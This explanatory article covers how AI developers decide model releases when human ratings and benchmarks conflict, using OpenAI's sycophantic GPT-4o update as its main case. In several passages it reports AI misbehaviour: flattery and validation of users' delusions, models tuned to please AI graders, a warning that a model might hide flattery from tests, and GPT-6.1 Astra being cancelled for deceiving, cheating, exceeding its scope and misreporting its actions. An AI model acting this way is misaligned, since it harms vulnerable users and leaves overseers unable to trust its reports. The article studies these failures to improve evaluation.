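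By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the change. By that account, OpenAI first instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" and later to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The earlier instruction may have made the problem worse, but OpenAI traced it mainly to training.

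OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company tested the combined model before launch, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

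OpenAI's existing offline tests generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing.

A few specialists were uneasy about OpenAI's update despite its good test results. The company launched it because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

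### What the New York Times added

In November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Other newspapers reprinted it, including the Khaleej Times, whose version, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes how OpenAI chose the update.

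OpenAI tested many candidates for intelligence and safety, then gave the handful that scored highest to some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off.

Most of this fits OpenAI's own account, but the newspaper goes further on two points. The first is the importance of daily use. According to the summary of the investigation in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, return rates had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success, and managers approved HH to improve them. OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" only as one of several things it looks at in an A/B test.

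The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. In The Decoder's summary, the Model Behavior team told managers that HH was too sycophantic. OpenAI says the testers never explicitly flagged this. Both could be roughly true if the team objected to the tone and people later recognised this as a complaint about sycophancy. The difference matters because overruling a specific warning is a worse mistake than overruling a vague feeling.

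HH was also the best of several candidates, so its A/B result probably exaggerated its popularity, though luck would have added very little if the test had enough users. The greater danger was that the candidates differed in how much they flattered people. If users reward flattery, choosing the most popular candidate tends to select the most flattering one, and a larger test makes that more likely.

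### Users against expert testers

The usual conflict at a preference gate is between good benchmark results and poor human ratings. In this case, OpenAI's candidate did well on benchmarks and with users, but expert testers disagreed. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. That is fair, but A/B tests also record human judgement, so OpenAI was partly choosing between the judgement of its users and that of its testers.

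The users' approval was weak evidence because OpenAI had just trained the model to get it. Suppose approval is the sum of usefulness and flattery, each measured in points. The old model scores 10 for usefulness and 2 for flattery, for a total of 12. Training on approval produces a model that scores 9 and 5, for a total of 14. An A/B test would correctly show that users like the new model more, even though it is less useful, and repeating the test would give the same result.

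An independent check has to measure something that the training didn't reward, such as accuracy or how often the model sides with both people in a dispute. Another panel of ordinary raters might not have helped, since the model's approval tends to sway them too.

The expert testers had two advantages over users. They knew the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, so they could judge the model's behaviour against a written standard rather than by whether they enjoyed it. They also spent a long time with the model, and praise that can seem sincere at first is less convincing after the model has praised several bad ideas.

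One correct warning doesn't show that expert testers are usually right. Outsiders tend to hear about testers' doubts only when a launch goes wrong. To know how much weight to give those doubts, a team would need a record of every launch, including those where the testers were uneasy and nothing went wrong.

Preference ratings can miss serious harm, because a user who is losing touch with reality may well rate the chatbot highly. The Decoder reports that The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update can't account for all of these cases, because it was in use for only a few days. Sam Altman had been getting worrying emails from users since March, and the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

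### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned an alpha phase, in which volunteers can explain what they dislike instead of only giving a thumbs-down. But people who volunteer to test a chatbot may like it more than most users do.

Outside researchers doubted that sycophancy had a quick solution. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a trustworthy AI research group at Stanford University, told Goldman that fully addressing it would require substantial changes to how developers train models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that a model told not to flatter might learn to avoid flattery only "when it'll be obvious". Such a model could pass a sycophancy test and still flatter people in ordinary use, so testers would need new,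 less obvious cases for each release.

OpenAI began reporting sycophancy results in the system card for GPT-5 in August 2025. But it also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users objected strongly. Within days it restored the old model for paying customers. In October it brought back a warmer tone and a choice of personalities because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, according to The Decoder. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

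It's reasonable to want a friendly chatbot, so the users who wanted GPT-4o back weren't simply mistaken. A model can be warm without agreeing with everything its user says. A developer can let people choose the tone, as long as it tests every personality for sycophancy and doesn't assume the most popular one is the safest.

Commercial pressure still made relying on users' approval tempting, but OpenAI has since used live tests in other ways. In August 2026, it released the updated GPT-5.6 Sol despite a worse offline self-harm result. The reassuring evidence from live use was a count of undesirable replies, which flattering users doesn't improve.

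## What should a team do when ratings and benchmarks disagree?

When raters dislike a candidate that did well on benchmarks, or the reverse, the team should find out why before deciding which result to believe. The disagreement may come from sampling error, or the two tests may cover different tasks. The benchmark may be faulty, or the raters may be biased. The candidate may also really have improved in one way and become worse in another. It makes sense to check for these causes in that order, because the first two checks mostly use data the team already has.

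### Finding the cause

Benchmark scores have sampling error too. When two models answer the same questions, the difference between their scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that on a 500-question benchmark, the candidate correctly answers 30 questions that the incumbent misses, and the incumbent correctly answers 20 that the candidate misses. The candidate is then 2 percentage points ahead, but by McNemar's test, two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time. If raters narrowly prefer the incumbent, there may be no disagreement to explain. The team can collect more ratings and add more benchmark questions, but it should decide how many in advance, because a team that keeps adding data until the result looks right will often get that result by chance.

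If both results hold up, the next step is to split them by task. Suppose people prefer the candidate's answers 60% of the time on code and 45% of the time on writing. Its overall win rate would be 57% on a test with 80% code and 20% writing, but 48% if those proportions were reversed. Both figures are correct, but only one can match the mix of tasks that the product's users ask for. If the benchmark and the raters still disagree about code after the split, the mix of tasks doesn't explain that disagreement.

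An average score over several tasks could hide the harm a small change does to one of them. Commey tested additions to the prompts of two small models and found that some improved results on one task but worsened them on another. In the worst case, adding a set of general rules cut one model's passes on a test of citing sources from 26 out of 30 to 9.

Splitting the results by task can produce misleading differences. With 2,000 comparisons and 20 tasks, each task gets 100 comparisons and a margin of error of about 10 points. One of the 20 will probably show a significant difference by chance, so the team should confirm any surprising result on new prompts.

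The team can check whether a benchmark has leaked by writing new questions of the same kind and running both models on them. Scores may drop only because the new questions are harder, so the team should compare the gap between the models on each set. If the candidate leads by 6 points on the old questions but ties on the new ones, its developer has probably let the old questions into the training data or tuned the model to them.

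New questions won't expose a bad scoring method if the team scores them in the same way, so people also have to read a sample of the scored answers. The code-hosting company GitHub did this for a system that detects passwords and access keys left in code by mistake. Its *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how staff sorted errors by whether they came from the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset or the label. Labels from real use were particularly misleading. A developer might dismiss a warning because it was false, or because they had already replaced the key, had accepted the risk or needed to get on with their work. Counting every dismissal as a false alarm would penalise a model for correct warnings.

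Benchmarks that use an LLM judge need the same scrutiny. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, adding questions scored by the same grader would not correct the inflated score.

To check whether raters are biased, a team can have experts rate the disputed answers again without knowing which model wrote them or what the first raters chose. The sample has to include disputes where the raters favored the candidate as well as disputes where they went against it. If the experts see only the second kind, every rater mistake they find will help the candidate. They should also rate some undisputed answers, since raters and benchmarks can both be wrong about the same answer.

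If the experts reverse many of the choices because of factual errors, the original ratings were unreliable. If they agree with the raters, the benchmark is probably missing something. But experts may share the raters' preference for long or flattering answers, so the team also needs the content-preserving rewrites and sycophancy tests that researchers have used to isolate those biases.

Sometimes every check finds no problem, and the candidate really is better in one way and worse in another. Surge AI asked people to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5, label what was wrong with each answer (such as excessive length or the wrong tone), and explain each label. Raters slightly preferred GPT-4o overall, but their reasons were more informative than the score. Surge AI characterised GPT-4o as a sycophantic friend that tried to settle difficult emotional questions in one reply, and GPT-5 as a polite professional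 that asked follow-up questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be a similar case. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) reports that it came second on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, with 62 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, and cost an average of $4 per task, compared with $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. The article also reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found GPT-6.2 Astra very unstable and odd. A company that runs thousands of unattended jobs might reasonably choose the cheaper model, while a company whose staff talk to the model all day might not. More testing can measure the trade-off more precisely, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it.

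### Five decision rules

Before testing, a team should write down the rule it will use to turn several results into one decision. These are the main options.

| Rule | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | Small gains and losses that the team can price against each other, such as speed and cost | A large gain can hide an unacceptable loss |
| Separate minimum thresholds | Known failures with a clear limit | Each extra threshold is another chance to reject a good candidate |
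| Human veto | Faults that nobody has written a test for | The outcome depends on who is testing and what they like |
| Metric veto | Serious harms that a test detects reliably | The test may be wrong, and it misses everything else |
| Staged release decided by live use | Faults that appear only in real use and are easy to undo | Users bear the harm, and popular faults survive |

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* why Spotify doesn't rely on a weighted total of its metrics. Agreeing on the weights takes long research, a complicated formula makes results hard to understand, and one formula may not suit every part of a large business. Such totals also tend to leave out the checks that protect users from harm.

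Spotify instead releases a change only if it meets four separate conditions: at least one success measure improves significantly, every guardrail measure stays within an agreed limit, no measure gets significantly worse, and the experiment itself was sound. For example, a change meant to increase the time people spend on music might have podcast listening as a guardrail, so that music doesn't simply replace podcasts. The rule is for A/B tests of any product change, but it would work equally well with a win rate as the success measure and a violation rate as a guardrail.

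Each added guardrail makes a team more likely to reject a good model. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The team would reject about 89% of its good candidates and might conclude that its models had stopped improving.

One remedy is to make each test more sensitive. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable risk of rejecting a good change equally between the guardrails and the success condition. With ten guardrails and a total risk of 20%, each of the 11 tests is allowed a risk of 1.8%, so it needs about 98% power. This takes roughly twice as many ratings per test as 80% power does. Using fewer guardrails is another remedy, and it takes fewer ratings.

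The risk of the opposite error, approving a bad candidate, grows with the number of success measures if passing any one of them is enough for approval. A team with five such measures should test each at the 1% level to keep the overall risk at 5%. Adding guardrails doesn't increase this risk, because the candidate has to pass all of them.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 comes close to a metric veto. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered whether it stayed within its assigned scope and how it reported its actions. A weighted total could have let the gain in capability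 outweigh those results. OpenAI doesn't give every safety test a veto, as its release of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol a month earlier showed.

The case for letting live use decide is that no offline test includes real users. Microsoft makes this argument for progressive rollout, in which a new feature reaches a few users first and more as results come in. This limits how many people a bad model affects, but it doesn't help much with rare harms or with harmful behavior that users enjoy.

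*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that live tests can also shape models over time. A company that keeps an update only when it improves user retention is doing by hand something similar to a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the reward is 1 or 0 and the software updates the model only after a success. Over many updates, the company will select for whatever brings people back, even if nobody trained for that. The argument is sound, but the pressure from a handful of releases a year is weak compared with thousands of training steps. It becomes much stronger if the company tests many variants for each release.

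### Non-inferiority margins

A guardrail needs a precise definition of "not worse". An ordinary significance test doesn't supply one, because a test with a small sample can miss a real loss. Non-inferiority testing instead assumes that the candidate is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise.

The non-inferiority margin, Δ, is the largest loss the team decides in advance to accept. If higher scores are better, the two hypotheses are

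H₀: candidate − incumbent ≤ −Δ

H₁: candidate − incumbent > −Δ

The candidate passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above −Δ. For a violation rate, where lower is better, the whole interval must lie below +Δ. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this kind of test when a candidate has another advantage, such as lower cost or a simpler design, and only has to avoid being meaningfully worse than the model it would replace.

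*MemStrata* (2026) used the method to decide whether other models could replace the question-answering model in a system for looking up stored information. The product owner accepted a margin of 3 points before anyone graded the answers. One candidate, GLM 5.3 flash, passed with 462 of 500 questions right, against 463 for the existing model.

The other replacement, Muse Spark 1.3, failed. On the 269 questions reserved for its test, it got 240 right and the existing model got 246. The difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.31), but that didn't show the models were equal. The lower limit for the difference was −5.4 points, beyond the margin of 3, so the data were compatible with a loss that the product owner had already called too large.

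A team has to set the margin before it sees the results, because any result will pass with a wide enough margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) also used a margin of 3 points, to test whether compressed coding models had lost too much accuracy on 542 tasks, but openly states that it was chosen after seeing the data. For two of the model sizes, one method gave a *p*-value of 0.051 and another gave 0.041, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. A slightly wider margin would have made both methods pass, and a slightly narrower one would have made both fail. The compressed models may well be good enough, but the test adds little evidence for that because the researchers could already see roughly which margins would produce a pass.

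The right margin depends on how a loss would affect users, which a statistician can't decide alone. If the incumbent's violation rate is 2%, a margin of 0.5 percentage points would allow a quarter more violations. Small losses can also accumulate. If each of five releases raised the rate by 0.5 points, it would go from 2% to 4.5%, even though each release was within the margin of the one before. A team can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier model.

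### A worked release decision

Suppose a candidate wins 54% of 2,000 independent comparisons with the incumbent, with no ties. The 95% interval is about 52% to 56%, so people do seem to prefer it. Raters also check each model's answers to 2,000 safety prompts. They find 60 violations from the candidate (3%) and 40 from the incumbent (2%). The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.03 × 0.97/2,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/2,000) ≈ 0.0049

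or 0.49 points, which gives an interval of roughly 0 to 2 points around the measured increase of 1 point.

Before the test, the team set a margin of 0.5 points for the increase in the violation rate. The candidate fails because the upper end of the interval is far above that margin. The interval also includes increases smaller than 0.5 points, so the data don't prove that the true increase is larger than the margin. But under this rule, a candidate passes only if the data rule out an increase that large.

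A weighted total could have approved the candidate, which is 4 points above an even win rate and 1 point worse on violations. It would come out ahead unless the team gave a point of violations at least four times the weight of a point of preference. Someone who saw the interval before choosing the margin could also have proposed 2 points, which would let violations double, and the candidate would just have passed.

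The test has another problem, which is that 2,000 prompts are too few for such a narrow margin. If both models had a true violation rate of 2%, the candidate would have only about a 20% chance of passing. Giving an equally safe candidate an 80% chance takes roughly

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 12,300

prompts per model. At a dollar per rating and one rating per answer, that is about $24,600. The number falls if both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones. A team that can't afford the larger test should admit before testing that it can't enforce a margin of 0.5 points.

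A larger test probably wouldn't help this candidate pass, though. If the true rates are 3% and 2%, more prompts would only make the failure clearer. The team would do better to read the 60 bad answers first. If many of them have the same fault, such as wrong drug doses, the developer can retrain the model and test it again, using new prompts because the retraining will have drawn on the old ones.

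Now suppose that adjusting for length cuts the win rate to 50.5%. The interval becomes about 48% to 53%, or slightly wider because the effect of length is itself an estimate. The candidate would fail a gate that requires a clear preference win, but it would narrowly pass one that only rules out a win rate more than 2 points below even, since the lower end of the interval is 48.3%. The team therefore has to decide before the test which gate to use and whether the raw or the adjusted win rate counts.

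To see which figure is fairer, the team could take 200 pairs in which the candidate's answer was longer and won, and ask people who don't know the models' names whether the extra text was useful. If most of it is padding, the 50.5% figure is fairer.

The candidate's real win rate doesn't change the safety result, but it affects how much users lose by waiting. If it is 54%, holding the candidate back denies users a model they would somewhat prefer. If it is 50.5%, they lose almost nothing, so there is little reason to argue for an exception.

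### Can a feeling stop a release?

A team can't decide every release on numbers alone, because testers sometimes notice a fault that nobody has measured. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update whose responses flattered users, OpenAI promised to let such observations block a launch. It also concluded that staff should be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing.

One objection is that such a veto is arbitrary. Willison took OpenAI's description of its "vibe checks" as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes". A tester who says a model feels slightly off gives engineers nothing specific to fix and managers no way to tell a serious fault from a matter of taste. Other testers might have approved the same model. Managers could use a vague veto to delay a model they dislike for other reasons, or ignore it when a launch is urgent.

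A team can answer much of this objection by turning the tester's flag into a measured test before release. The tester saves the conversations that seemed wrong, and colleagues try to name the fault, so "it feels off" might become "it praises bad plans". Someone then writes new prompts that should reveal the fault, runs both models on them, and decides how large a difference will count before looking at the answers. The original conversations shouldn't count towards the result, because the tester picked them for being bad.

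Such a test can be small. Suppose the team is worried about flattery. If the incumbent tells both people they are right in 25% of disputes and the candidate does so in 35%, testing each model on about 330 disputes gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team could finish the test in a day using an LLM judge that people have checked on this task.

Naming the fault is hard. Before the GPT-4o launch, for example, a test based on the testers' complaints about tone might have found nothing alarming. A clean result should therefore weaken a tester's objection but not necessarily end it. A sensible compromise is to let any expert tester pause a release for a fixed time, perhaps a week, while the team looks for evidence. If the team finds none, a named person decides whether to release the model and records the reason.

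A pause also does little harm when the current model works well. Users lose little by waiting a week for a friendlier chatbot, although the company may lose some sales. But if the candidate fixes a dangerous fault in the current model, the team may have to release it while still investigating the disagreement.

### What companies that deploy models do

Companies that build products on language models usually start with automatic checks, because they change their systems too often to hire raters each time. Engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox run about 150 standard queries on every proposed change to its AI assistant. Kulkarni and colleagues report that results come back in under ten minutes. The queries include known difficulties, such as questions in other languages and questions that have no answer in the user's files.

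Dropbox applies its measures with three levels of strictness. A missing citation blocks a change outright. Numerical measures have limits, such as a score of at least 0.85 for finding the right sources and a response time of no more than five seconds for 95% of requests. Dropbox tracks tone, formatting and narrative quality on dashboards but doesn't block changes over them. This is almost the opposite of OpenAI's promise to treat personality as a blocking concern. Dropbox's approach suits a tool for finding work documents, where a wrong source does more damage than an awkward sentence, but it would be a poor rule for a chatbot that people confide in.

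GitHub set up its password detector in a similar way. GitHub wanted fewer false alarms, but a version could advance only if recall, the share of real passwords and keys it caught, stayed within a preset range. Versions also had to meet limits on speed, cost and reliability. On the offline test data, the system cut false alarms by 95% while keeping recall within the range. GitHub doesn't publish the range, so outsiders can't tell how many real leaks it was willing to miss.

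For that project, GitHub recommends letting software handle the clear, low-risk cases and having people review those where the automatic judge has low confidence, where its verdict conflicts with the label, or where a mistake would be serious. People also check a sample of the high-confidence cases, since those verdicts can be wrong too. This works well for finding errors and correcting labels, but it would give a biased win rate unless the team corrected for people having reviewed mostly difficult cases.

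GitHub tests models for Copilot, its programming assistant, on a much larger scale, with more than 4,000 offline tests. In some, engineers break one of about 100 software projects and see whether the model can repair it. Others use more than 1,000 technical questions, and an LLM judge marks the complicated answers. Staff regularly audit the judge. Some employees also switch to a new model in their own work before customers get it. GitHub repeats the offline tests every day on the models already in use to catch any decline.

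GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company evaluates new models that suggest code as programmers type. Developers inside and outside the company compare models side by side and comment on readability, trust and "taste", while specialists in particular programming languages look for faults that general testers miss. GitHub then runs an A/B test and releases the model only if it brings statistically significant improvements in real work. GitHub doesn't say what happens when the developers dislike a model that does well in the A/B test.

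Copilot also shows how a live measure can go wrong. GitHub first tried to maximise the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. It later realised that this could favour short, simple suggestions, which people accept readily but save them little work. A slow model can also have a higher acceptance rate, because it shows fewer suggestions. After developers complained, GitHub added other measures, including how much of the accepted text stays in the code. The new model raised that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

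After release, Dropbox scores a sample of live answers with the same methods it uses offline and tracks the results over one, six and 24 hours. A sharp drop in scores alerts the engineers, who can immediately restore the previous version. They also add the worst answers to the next test set, which should bring the offline tests closer to real use over time.

Thomson Reuters (2025), which sells research tools to lawyers and other professionals, checks whether a new model can reason accurately over long documents, support its conclusions with clear citations, behave consistently and fit the way customers work. If the model falls short, the company delays the release until it has dealt with the problem. Public benchmarks don't measure most of these qualities, so the company runs its own tests.

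### Has a human rating ever stopped a release?

No developer seems to have published a case in which it cancelled a candidate model because raters preferred the existing one. Such cases may still go unreported, since companies have little reason to announce a model that nobody outside has seen, and a developer can retrain a disappointing candidate and give the next version the same name.

In the clearest public cases, users' complaints changed a decision after launch, as with the GPT-4o update and the removal of older models when GPT-5 arrived. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the apologies and "strategic retreat" that followed GPT-5's release. Some users had lost a model their work depended on. A preference test that compared single answers could easily have missed this, because it wouldn't measure how people felt about losing the old model.

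GPT-6.1 Astra is the best-documented case of a company stopping a model before release, but the evidence came from alignment tests. Stopping a release over those results is easier to defend in public than stopping one over a low win rate, since few people would want a more deceptive model, however pleasant it was to use. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. That objection is strongest when a model could harm people who never chose to use it, whereas a developer can reasonably decide for itself whether its customers will accept wordy answers.
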